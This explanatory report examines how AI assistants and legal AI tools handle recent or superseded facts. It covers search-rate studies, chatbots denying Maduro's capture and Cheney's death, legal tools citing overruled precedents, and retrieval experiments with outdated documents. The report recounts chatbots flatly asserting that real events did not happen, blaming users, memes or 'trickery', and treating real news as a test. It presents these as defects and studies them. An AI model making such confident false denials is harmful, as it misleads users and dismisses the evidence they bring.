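Models differ greatly in how often they search. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. These were everyday prompts, so a low number doesn't mean that a model missed any news.

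The researchers then swapped the search instructions of several OpenAI models. The older o4-mini searched on 634 prompts under its own instructions and 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 prompts under its own instructions and 169 under those of o4-mini. A developer can therefore change how often a model searches by rewriting its instructions, but most of the difference between these two models remained.

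Searching every time would not necessarily give better answers. On the prompts for which GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, its factual accuracy averaged 3.50 out of 5 with the search and 2.81 without it. Claude scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without it. A language model gave these scores, which were within one point of human ratings in only 67% to 77% of cases, so Claude's small drop may not be real.

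The wording of the question matters too. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested models on 200 questions drawn from news articles published on November 17 and 18, 2025, after the models' training. Some questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent" or "latest".

| Model | Searched when the question had a time cue | Searched when it had none |
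|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

The study is preliminary. The researchers ran each question once and chose the list of cues after the experiment. But the study may help explain the Maduro answers, because Wired's question had no date and none of the listed cues. The question has the same form as "Why did the US invade Panama and capture its leader, Manuel Noriega?", which a model can answer from training data because the invasion happened decades ago.

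A model can also lack an answer and still not search. Mistral Small did not search for 152 of the news questions, and on 90 of those it chose "not enough information", even though its search tool could have supplied the information.

### "I have no record of this" and "this did not happen"

An assistant that hasn't searched can still be honest by saying that it has no record of the event. To say that the event did not happen, it needs evidence against it. Whether a missing record counts as evidence depends on how likely the record would be to exist if the event were real:

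odds after finding no record = odds before × P(no record if it happened) / P(no record if it did not)

Training data that end in September 2024 contain no record of a capture in January 2026, whether or not it took place, so the missing record doesn't change the odds that it did. But suppose a news search at 9 am would miss a story this big one time in 100. If it finds nothing, the odds that the story is true fall to about a hundredth of what they were, so "I searched and found no reports" is a good reason for doubt. It would be a much weaker reason if the event were obscure or only ten minutes old.

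A US raid to seize a foreign president was very unlikely beforehand, so ChatGPT had reason to doubt it, but not to deny it flatly. The question was itself some evidence, because people seldom ask why something happened unless they have heard that it did. The assistant has to check, because accepting the user's premise on trust is no safer. Stanford HAI describes chatbots doing much worse when a question's premise was slightly wrong.

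An earlier, less surprising case suggests that the strangeness of the news was not the main problem. On November 5, 2025, the columnist Gary Abernathy asked ChatGPT what day Dick Cheney died, to confirm the date for an article. Cheney, a former US vice president, had died two days earlier at 84, but ChatGPT replied, "As of now, he is still living" (*I asked ChatGPT what day Dick Cheney died*). It presented old information as current, which is the same fault as giving Monday's reservoir level "as of 08:00 today".

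When Abernathy objected, ChatGPT blamed viral posts and memes. It couldn't open a link to a New York Times report, but it still said there was no credible evidence of the death. In the same reply, it offered to check the major news outlets, which suggests it hadn't yet done so. It accepted the news only after Abernathy sent a second link, to Newsweek.

Developers can add some facts by hand. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic's standing instructions for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president, because the model would otherwise deny it. The model's training data included Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, which made the true statement that he was president look false. Anthropic dropped the sentence for Claude 4.7, which has a cutoff of January 2026. This works for facts that stay true for years, but developers can't add each day's news before someone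 asks about it.

### When real news looks like fiction

Even an assistant that searches may treat what it finds as false. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 without an internet connection. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025) reports that the model denied that it was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery until it had live information.

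*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) describes a milder form of the problem in February 2026, when Gemini 3 Pro could search. Its answers were nearly always reasonable, but in its visible reasoning it treated real news as satire, a simulation or a test. It correctly named the head of the US Department of War after reasoning that the search results strongly suggested "alternate reality or satire". In another case it took the current date in its prompt as more evidence of a test. So giving a model the date is necessary but may not be enough.

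Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated this "date confusion" in June 2026, using 800 prompts that asked Gemini to summarize documents dated 2026. It traced the problem largely to the example answers used in fine-tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model how to respond. In one experiment, the team trained a Gemini model on answers written by another Gemini model. A small part of the training set consisted of prompts that mentioned dates. Replacing the answers to these prompts with answers from another developer's dataset prevented the confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Developers may therefore need to add good examples of how to handle recent dates rather than only remove bad ones.

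Other reports from 2026 show that assistants kept denying current facts after the Maduro case. In a trial that Full Fact began in February, Grok corrected a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani but then said that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. OpenAI and Google objected that the trial used programming interfaces instead of the products most people use. That objection doesn't apply to Wired's test, which used the ordinary free versions.

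Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* recounts a conversation about American foreign policy in which the blogger mentioned Maduro's capture in passing. The chatbot insisted that Maduro was still president and in Caracas. This is only an anecdote, but a passing mention seems particularly risky because the user hasn't asked a question that would prompt a search.

In March 2026, Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war* (2026) asked the three assistants about the reported death of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. It found errors in the details but does not report that any of them denied the death. Unlike Wired's question, its prompt made it obvious that the assistants should search, because it gave the date, referred to "the last 48 hours" and asked for sources. The result shows that assistants could handle sudden news when given such a prompt.

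### Expected behaviour or a product defect

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" and reminded readers that AI platforms are likely to be out of date. CJR replied that this shifts responsibility to users, who can't see how a system routes their questions. CJR called it "a product defect" if a company advertises real-time search and its product doesn't use it to answer a straightforward question about the news.

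Wired's explanation is correct for a language model on its own, but Wired tested products that could search, and Claude answered correctly despite its own cutoff. The cutoff explains why ChatGPT had no information about the capture, but not why it said that Maduro was still in power or why it blamed the headlines.

CJR's argument is strongest against Perplexity, which promised real-time answers to any question. OpenAI was more careful in its marketing, saying that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask". Failing to search doesn't strictly break that promise, though most people would expect ChatGPT to search when asked about the news. OpenAI could also argue that an undated question isn't straightforward. One of Abernathy's readers advised always giving ChatGPT the current date when asking about recent events, which is useful advice, but few users would know they need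 it.

The denial in January was a defect even if such errors are expected. Cheney's death had exposed nearly the same fault two months earlier, so OpenAI had less excuse. Assistants that don't search every time will inevitably miss some searches they needed, but flat denials are easier to prevent. A developer could require the assistant to search before it denies an event that may have happened after its training, and to say it doesn't know if the search fails. This would require far fewer searches than looking up every question. It would probably have prevented ChatGPT's denial, but perhaps not Perplexity's, if Perplexity did search and found only old pages.

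## Legal research tools that relied on overruled cases

When researchers tested AI tools for lawyers in 2024, they found the tools stating overruled law as if it were current. This happened even though the tools search databases in which every court decision has a date and the database companies' editors record which decisions later courts have rejected. News assistants, by contrast, gave outdated answers partly because they failed to search or found pages without a usable date.

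### How the law marks a superseded decision

In common-law countries such as the US, judges follow earlier decisions on similar facts, called precedents. A later court can overrule a precedent, declaring that courts should no longer follow it. The old decision stays in the databases unchanged, so its text doesn't show that it was overruled.

A citator is a service that lists the later decisions citing a case and labels how each one treated it. Examples are LexisNexis's Shepard's, Bloomberg Law's BCite, and KeyCite on Thomson Reuters's Westlaw platform. Their editors read new decisions and attach coloured flags to the old ones, so a lawyer who opens an overruled case sees a warning beside it.

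The labels require judgement, because a court may overrule a precedent, criticize its reasoning or "distinguish" it (find that it doesn't apply to the facts at hand). *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which the main citators missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments.

### The Stanford tests of 2024

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial tools between March and May 2024. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searched case law and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, from Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, searched only articles by the company's own lawyers. The team, mostly from Stanford University, also tested GPT-4 without search, and registered its questions in advance so that it could not pick the ones the tools got wrong.

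Of the 202 questions, 80 covered general legal research, 30 asked for simple facts such as the year of a decision, 22 contained a false premise, and 70 had answers that depended on the time or place. Eleven of those 70 were about law that a court had recently changed. Legal experts scored every answer by hand.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. This definition covers answers that accurately repeat an overruled rule from a real case, as well as answers that invent material. An answer counted as incomplete if the tool refused to respond, did not address the question or gave no source for a correct statement.

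| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated on recently changed law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 3 of 11 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 6 of 11 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 3 of 11 |
| GPT-4 without search | 49% | 8% | 43% | 9 of 11 |

All four did worse on recently changed law than overall. Eleven questions are too few to measure the difference, but it makes sense that these were harder, since most of the text about a recently changed law was written before the change.

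The study has no separate figure for overruled cases. It groups them with sources from the wrong court, statute or jurisdiction in a category called "inapplicable authority". That category contributed to 38% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 23% of Westlaw's and 34% of Practical Law's, or roughly 12 to 15 answers per tool. Overruled cases therefore contributed to a minority of each tool's hallucinated answers.

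These rates are out of date, because LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the tests and both companies have since launched other products. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult questions and did not try to estimate how often lawyers encountered errors in ordinary work.

### The abortion standard after *Dobbs*

In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not place an "undue burden" on abortion before a fetus is viable. On June 24, 2022, it overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Courts now apply rational basis review, a much weaker test that a law passes if it is rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

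More than a year later, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI which standard applies to abortion regulations under the US Constitution. Their preprint quotes the reply: "Currently, the 'undue burden' test" from *Casey* "is the governing standard". The tool cited *Planned Parenthood of the Heartland v. Reynolds*. This was a trial question, so the table does not include it.

*Reynolds* is a real case, and no court had overturned it. The study doesn't give its full citation, but it was probably an Iowa Supreme Court decision that *What About Iowa Women* (Stafford, 2022) dates to June 17, 2022, a week before *Dobbs*. The decision's text on FindLaw contains almost the same words as the AI's answer: "For now", the *Casey* test "remains the governing standard". But the Iowa judges were interpreting their own state's constitution and expected the US Supreme Court's coming opinion to give them further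 guidance. If this was the source, Lexis+ AI changed "for now", written in June 2022, to "currently" and applied a statement about Iowa's constitution to the federal one.

LexisNexis almost certainly had the information that *Dobbs* overruled *Casey*, because it owns Shepard's, whose editors would hardly have missed the decision. The study doesn't report which flag *Casey* had, but it does report that *Reynolds* appeared in the tool's list of sources with a positive Shepard's symbol. That symbol may have been correct for *Reynolds*, but the rule in the answer came from *Casey*. A lawyer who checked only the linked case would have found a real decision in good standing that seemed to support the answer.

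Practical Law AI made the same error on a similar question, and in this case the sources were certainly up to date. All three articles it cited discuss the overruling, and one has "After the Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. Copilot's answer about Pope Francis had the same fault.

Lexis+ AI also presented a California rule on searching cars, from a case called *Arturo D.*, as good law. It supported this by citing *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned the rule.

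Westlaw, by contrast, sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. One answer included a limit on the powers of certain courts that came from a 2003 Missouri decision, which the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. The researchers suspect that Westlaw wrote its statements first, then added citations and left out any case with a red flag. If so, Westlaw dropped the citation but kept the outdated claim. That left readers worse off than if it had ignored the flag, because with the citation, a lawyer could have opened the case and seen the warning.

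### Replies from the vendors and later changes

The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters tool, Practical Law AI. According to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), the company objected that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool for such questions. The objection was reasonable, but Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to that tool three times. After the company granted access, AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Practical Law AI, partly because it answered far more of the questions.

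LexisNexis (2024) replied that the study showed its tool outperforming its competitors in several areas. It also repeated its promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations". That promise covers only the links, and the link in the *Casey* answer led to a real case, so the answer did not break the promise.

LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the 2024 results, because the study does not cover LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, released that August. A software company's blog post, *Best AI Tools for Legal Research in 2026* (2026), describes Protégé as checking every case it cites against Shepard's and flagging any that a court has overruled or questioned. This should catch an answer that cites *Casey* directly, but it might miss one that cites *Reynolds* unless the software also checks the cases that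 *Reynolds* relies on.

Vaquill AI's *Lexis AI vs Westlaw AI*, a comparison by a competitor, lists a KeyCite feature called "Overruling Risk", which warns about cases that depend on an overruled one. Thomson Reuters' *AI Legal Research Comparison for Small Law Firms* calls the citator "your best protection against hallucinations", which is good advice as long as the lawyer looks up the case that the rule came from. Neither blog tested whether the "Overruling Risk" warnings reach the AI's answers.

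*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested Westlaw and Lexis more recently, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance laws in the 50 states. The test did not involve overruled cases. Lexis+ AI got 64% right and Westlaw AI 58%, when answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers helped build, scored 83%. The official answers had gaps, which the researchers corrected only for STARA, so the scores for Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI may be slightly too low.

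Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws in the official answers. When asked which states could deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, it left out both Alabama, which has such a law, and Alaska, which doesn't. A reader of that list can't tell whether a missing state has no such law or the search missed it. The assistants that denied Maduro's capture also treated a missing record as evidence that something didn't exist or hadn't happened.

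*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

### Can a model recognize an overruling?

If a citator has not yet processed a new decision, a model could in principle read it and work out which precedents it overrules. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley tested this in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), using 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which a majority of the court had explicitly overruled the earlier case. They gave five models the full text of the later case, with a median length of about 17,600 words, and asked which case or cases it overruled, whether it overruled a named earlier case, and whether that earlier case had overruled the later one.

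| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 1% | 97% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models relied on simple logic, such as the fact that an earlier case can't overrule a later one, instead of understanding the opinions. The study's design makes this hard to establish, because the right answer to the second question was always "true" and the right answer to the third was always "false". A model that tended to answer "false" would do badly on the second and well on the third. Gemini 2.5 Pro also named the overruled cases far more often than it confirmed them. It answered "unknown" to 131 of the 236 confirmation questions, which suggests excessive caution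 more than an inability to read the opinion.

GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times but wrongly denied the overruling 55 times. A false denial is the more dangerous error, because a lawyer could take it as confirmation that the precedent still stands. When asked to name the overruled case, GPT-5 scored 82% on decisions since 1954 but 35% on those before 1882, though only 17 decisions were that old.

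The test was easier than real research in one way, because the models already had the later opinion. A tool that retrieves only the old case gets no information about its overruling. Newer models will probably score higher, and Zhang and colleagues warned that some of their results could soon be out of date.

Demir and Canbaz tested less clear-cut treatments. They gave models the passages in which 239 later decisions discussed an earlier case, and asked the models to choose a label for how the later decision treated the earlier one. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 79% of the time with five broad labels, but it recognized only 21 of the 30 cases that a court had invalidated. For 46 of the 239 pairs, experts considered more than one detailed label acceptable. In another ten pairs, commercial citators had wrongly flagged a neutral mention as negative.

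### Why a case can't simply be current or outdated

Many decisions settle several points of law, and a later court may overrule only one of them. According to Magesh and colleagues, Westlaw gives a case a red flag if even one of the points it settles no longer holds. Suppose a 1995 decision sets both a deadline for appeals and a rule about evidence, and a court overrules only the deadline in 2015. A tool that discards every red-flagged case loses a valid authority on evidence, while a tool that ignores the flag may give the overruled deadline. To avoid both errors, the tool must identify which point the flag concerns.

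The answer also depends on the jurisdiction. State courts can interpret their own constitutions differently from the federal one, so *Dobbs* did not automatically end the undue burden test in Iowa. An opinion published by Iowa Courts in June 2023 described the test as still intact, but the state's supreme court adopted rational basis review in 2024, in a decision available on FindLaw.

| Was undue burden the governing test? | June 20, 2022 | June 2023 | End of 2024 |
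|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | Yes | No | No |
| Iowa Constitution | Yes | Yes | No |

In June 2023, a single "overruled" label on *Casey* would have been right for the federal question but misleading for the Iowa one. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should check whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim for the relevant place, date and court.

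A court can also reverse the decision that made a rule invalid. In spring 2024, Practical Law AI answered that people under domestic violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals region that includes Texas. The researchers marked this as wrong because in 2023 the region's appeals court had struck down the federal ban on gun possession by people under such orders. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision on June 21, 2024, so an "unconstitutional" label that a tool had saved in April would have been out of date by July.

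Lawyers sometimes need superseded law, for example when a dispute concerns events that happened before the law changed. A date filter works well for statutes. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes a system that takes the relevant date from the question and searches only the versions in force on that date. Removing the filter substantially reduced accuracy.

The filter works because legislatures specify when a statute takes effect and when it ends. Court decisions rarely provide such clear dates, and a ruling can weaken an earlier one without mentioning it. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) considers this an unsolved problem for retrieval systems. It recommends that a system never infer such a change silently, but either rely on an authoritative source that recognizes the change or tell the user that the question requires legal interpretation.

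## Experiments that give models outdated documents

When a legal research tool states an overruled rule, an outside tester often can't tell whether the search returned outdated material or the model misused current material. Researchers avoided this problem in two sets of experiments by choosing which documents to give the model. For a test called HoH, Ouyang and colleagues took the documents from changes in Wikipedia. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) used advice and rules that had once been correct but had since been withdrawn or replaced.

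### Questions from Wikipedia's edits

HoH compares copies of Wikipedia saved at the start of each month from June to November 2024. The June copy named Lord de Mauley as Master of the Horse, a post in the British royal household, and the July copy named Lord Ashton of Hyde. Software spotted the changed sentence, and a language model wrote a question that both versions answer, "Who is the current Master of the Horse?" HoH stores the new answer as correct and the old one as outdated.

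Most edits don't change a fact, so finding the ones that do was difficult. The software began with 3.7 million pairs of old and new sentences. Simple rules removed about three-quarters of the pairs, including spelling corrections, and a small model trained on hand-labelled examples removed most of the rest. The remaining pairs yielded 96,124 questions. People checked 500 of these, and at least 98% passed on each measure of quality.

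Some of the "outdated" answers are still correct for the period they describe. One question is about the median income in Otago, New Zealand. The figure changed from $30,000 in one copy to $39,100 in the next, presumably because an editor had added data from a later census. The older figure counts as wrong only because the question doesn't specify a date.

### How often search returned the old version

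Ouyang and colleagues then built a search engine over both current and old versions of the articles. They counted how often current and old versions appeared in the top five results. The first two rows of the table count whole documents, and the other rows count passages from the documents that the second method found.

| Search method | Current version in top five | Outdated version in top five |
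|---|---|---|
| Matching words, ignoring dates | 87% | 88% |
| Matching words, favouring newer documents | 70% | 50% |
| Similarity of meaning | 73% | 55% |
| Similarity of meaning, then a re-ranker | 78% | 57% |
| TempRALM, a method that uses dates | 47% | 24% |
| MRAG, another method that uses dates | 32% | 6% |

Without dates, the search found the outdated version slightly more often than the current one. Favouring newer documents removed many outdated versions but also about a fifth of the current ones, probably because an article can be current without being new. If an editor corrected a sentence in July and nobody has edited the page since, a recency rule will lower the page's score in November.

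The re-ranker found more current passages but also more outdated ones, as expected, since it judges relevance without regard to time. MRAG almost eliminated outdated passages, but it missed the current passage for two-thirds of the questions.

### Outdated passages and merely distracting ones

A search also returns distracting passages, which are on the right subject but don't contain the answer. To find out whether outdated passages do more harm than distracting ones, Ouyang and colleagues bypassed the search and chose the passages for each question. Every model in the table received three passages, one of which was current. The two conditions differed only in whether one of the other passages was outdated or distracting. The remaining answers were "unsure".

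| Model | Correct, with two distracting passages | Wrong | Correct, with one outdated and one distracting passage | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 4% | 81% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 4% | 78% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 5% | 67% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 4% | 54% | 20% |

Meta makes Llama and Alibaba makes Qwen. The last number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. One outdated passage cut Llama-70B's accuracy by 12 percentage points, while increasing the number of distracting passages from two to six cut it by less than half a point.

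The models had today's date and each document's "last modified" time, and the prompt asked for an up-to-date answer. The order of the passages still made a large difference to accuracy. With only the current and the outdated passage in the prompt, Llama-70B was right 90% of the time when the current one came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen-7B did worse when the current passage came first (42%) than when it came last (70%). A model that compared the two dates would have done about equally well in either order.

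The models did worst when they had an outdated passage and no current one. Without any documents, Qwen-7B answered "unsure" to 97% of the questions and got 2% wrong. With an outdated passage and a distracting one, it got 71% wrong. Llama-70B's share of wrong answers rose from 29% to 83%.

HoH's scoring is harsh here because the prompt told models to use as few words as possible, which left little room for an answer like "Lord de Mauley, as of June". A second version allowed longer answers, but its prompt began each answer with the words "As of today, the most up-to-date and relevant information", so the claim to be current came from the prompt rather than the model. HoH is good evidence of which fact models pick from a set of passages, but it gives little indication of whether they would have been honest about the fact's age if the format had allowed it.

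The old passages were also earlier versions of the same article, so they resembled the current ones more closely than most outdated material on the web would, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. The resemblance probably makes HoH harder than an ordinary search in one respect, because the text contains few clues about which version is newer.

### Counting only answers that were right beforehand

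A wrong answer in HoH could have come from the outdated passage or from a gap in the model's knowledge. To isolate the errors caused by outdated documents, Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 "knowledge reversals": 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In one example, doctors used to prescribe beta blockers routinely after a heart attack, even when the patient's heart still pumped normally, but this is no longer advised. In another, US courts deferred to federal agencies' readings of unclear laws for four decades under a precedent called *Chevron*, until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024.

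Each item has a question, the current answer, the superseded answer and a short document supporting each. The researchers first asked the question without any document. If the model got it right, they asked again with the outdated document in the prompt:

poisoning rate = answers right without the document but not with it / answers right without the document

For example, Qwen-7B answered 51 of the 87 medical questions correctly on its own. When given an outdated document and told to follow it, the model failed to answer 39 of those 51 correctly (76%). The rate excludes the other 36 questions because the model got them wrong even without the document. Both unclear answers and answers that give the old advice count as failures.

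The name comes from research on attackers who plant false documents for AI systems to find. Here, the documents contain advice that was correct when issued, and no attacker is involved.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39 of 51 (76%) | 34 of 55 (62%) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 20 of 37 (54%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47 of 55 (85%) | 33 of 54 (61%) | 12 of 48 (25%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
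| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 of 56 (66%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 11 of 38 (29%) | 20 of 48 (42%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58 of 64 (91%) | 26 of 75 (35%) | 7 of 42 (17%) | 21 of 51 (41%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 74 of 83 (89%) | 12 of 46 (26%) | 2 of 18 (11%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |

The prompts for the Llama and Qwen rows told the model to follow the document, and the GPT-5.5 test probably used the same instruction. Larger models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released only months earlier, answered between 92% and 100% of the questions in each field correctly on its own. When given outdated documents, it still got wrong almost nine in ten of the medical questions it had answered correctly before. Its samples in the other fields are too small for a precise rate.

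When the researchers replaced the outdated medical documents with current ones, the open models answered at least 86 of the 87 questions correctly. Qwen-7B corrected 35 of its 36 earlier mistakes. These models follow the document whether it is outdated or current, which is why retrieval is useful when the document is current. Training a model to favor its memory over its documents would reduce poisoning, but it would also prevent most of those corrections.

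### What the prompt tells the model to do

The prompts in the table included the instruction "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation." A model that then gives the old answer is arguably following that instruction. Developers have a reason to write such instructions, since they add retrieval partly to correct what a model learned in training. But a test of the model's own judgement needs neutrally worded prompts.

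Ahmed and colleagues ran that comparison on the medical questions with the two smallest models. They varied both the instruction and the line introducing the document, which either gave only the year or called the document the "most current".

| Introduction to the document | Told to follow it? | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year only | No | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current", with the year | No | 61% | 34% |
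| Year only | Yes | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current", with the year | Yes | 76% | 66% |

The first row is the fairest measure of the problem because the models were under no pressure to believe the outdated document. Even so, Qwen lost 19 of its 51 correct answers and Llama lost 16 of its 53. Each model lost another 19 when instructed to follow the document, and neither regained any. In the other three fields, Qwen lost between 29% and 44% of its correct answers under neutral wording, and Llama lost between 15% and 17%.

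Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the "most current" label doesn't cause the effect, because it made no detectable difference once the prompt contained the instruction. This conclusion holds only for prompts with the instruction, since without it the false label raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61%. The age labels on cockpit radar displays had a similar effect on pilots. A RAG developer who introduces every search result as "the latest information" may have the same effect on the model.

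Both rates depend on artificial documents. In the neutral condition, the model saw only a single line such as "Retrieved documentation from 2015", followed by the recommendation, without a surrounding page or a competing source. A real guideline would usually contain more evidence of its age and more reasons to believe it. An automatic judge decided whether each answer was current. It agreed with the final human labels on 185 of 200 answers, so judging errors are unlikely to explain differences as large as those between the first and third rows.

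### The same document on two dates

In the experiments so far, the outdated and current documents made different recommendations, and a model might find one more plausible for reasons unrelated to time. Ahmed and colleagues therefore ran another test in which they kept the document the same and changed only the date of the question.

They used 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old rule stopped applying. *Chevron* illustrates the idea. Suppose a document from 1990 states that courts defer to agencies. If the question is set in 2020, the document is right, and if it is set in 2025, the document is wrong. The model chose between the old and the new answer on each date, with the same question and the same options. The researchers measured how far its choices changed:

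applicability gap = share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after it is superseded

A model scores 1 if it always switches at the right time and 0 if it ignores the date, even if it always gives the answer that is correct today.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
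| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, the two large models switched for only 6 and 7 of the 50 pairs. When the prompt also stated when the document stopped applying, Qwen-72B switched for all 50 with both the sentence and the table. Llama-70B switched for 47 with the sentence and 50 with the table.

Ahmed and colleagues take this to mean that models have the dates but don't use them reliably. Part of the result has a simpler explanation. The dates 1990 and 2025 don't show that a rule ended in 2024, so a model that doesn't remember the end date from its training can't work it out from those two dates. Once the prompt includes the end date, the model only has to compare two dates, which large models did almost perfectly and small ones often failed to do.

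On either reading, a publication date can't replace a validity interval. Statutes and storm warnings often come with an end date or a later message that replaces them. But someone usually has to find out when a medical recommendation on an old web page lapsed and add that date to the text. The experiment shows that a large model can then use the date, at least when choosing between two answers.

### What happens inside the models

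Ahmed and colleagues also examined the models' internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for every piece of the text. The researchers ran a prompt in which the document was still valid and copied the numbers at the position of the evaluation date. They then pasted these numbers into the run for the later date, when the document had lapsed, and checked whether the model's preference moved back towards the old answer.

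The swap moved the balance between the two answers by 23.08 logits (the raw scores a model assigns to possible next words) in Qwen-72B and by 7.82 in Llama-70B. The same swap at the document's own date, which was identical in both prompts, moved the balance by 0.04 and 0.03 logits, respectively.

Those large numbers are less informative than they look, because the swap took place at the first layer, where the model's internal values represent little more than the date itself. The swap was therefore almost the same as retyping the date in the prompt, which had nearly identical effects of 23.07 and 7.78 logits. The more interesting results come from the later layers, where the researchers traced how the date reached the position at which the model produces its answer. About three-quarters of the effect had arrived by layer 39 in Llama and four-fifths by layer 63 in Qwen.

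Early in processing, the models relied mostly on attention, the mechanism that moves information from one part of a text to another. The components involved also helped the models compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number exceeded a threshold. This suggests that the models use the same components to decide whether a document still applies as they use for other comparisons, which fits the simple explanation of the two-date test. But the evidence comes from 20 questions per model, chosen because the model already switched correctly on them, and it may not apply when a chatbot writes a free answer.

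The researchers tried to fix Qwen-7B's outdated answers by shifting its internal activations in the direction associated with current answers. This corrected at most 2 of 14 medical answers, which was no better than shifting the activations in random directions.

### Recognizing an old document and following it anyway

The small models may have followed outdated documents because they did not identify them as outdated. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by giving the models each medical recommendation with its date and the date of the question, and asking them to classify it as current, superseded or uncertain.

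Llama-8B labelled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded. But when a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it switched from the correct answer on 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly on its own, 32 times to the old recommendation. Qwen-7B labelled 76 of the 87 recommendations as uncertain. It had answered 49 of those 76 questions correctly on its own, but switched from the correct answer on 36 of them when given the document.

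Llama's perfect record is weaker evidence of recognition than it seems, because it also labelled 39 of the 87 current recommendations as superseded. It may have tended to give that label to anything with an earlier date. The judgement and the answer also came from separate prompts, one of which instructed the model to follow the document. More narrowly, the result does show that a model can warn about a document when asked, yet write an answer that doesn't take the warning into account. The scite assistant and the chatbots that summarized a paper stamped "RETRACTED" failed in much the same way.

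A developer therefore can't rely on the model to spot old documents unless the system makes it check for them before it answers. The check also has to be accurate, because Llama-8B would have lost 45% of the current advice if it had discarded everything it labeled superseded.

### A misleading date beside the right text

The models that Ahmed and colleagues and HoH tested in most detail date from 2024. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) includes two of the strongest current models. The experiment gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with the time of its last revision and the date on which a system had supposedly collected it. Collection date is another name for retrieval time, so it should have no bearing on which version is newer.

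One pair concerned the ice hockey player Jordan Harris. The August 2024 version listed him with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the July 8, 2025 version listed him with the Boston Bruins. The question was which team he played for on July 16, 2025. In one condition, the newer version had a collection date of July 16 and the older version had a collection date of July 17. In the other, the researchers swapped those dates and changed nothing else.

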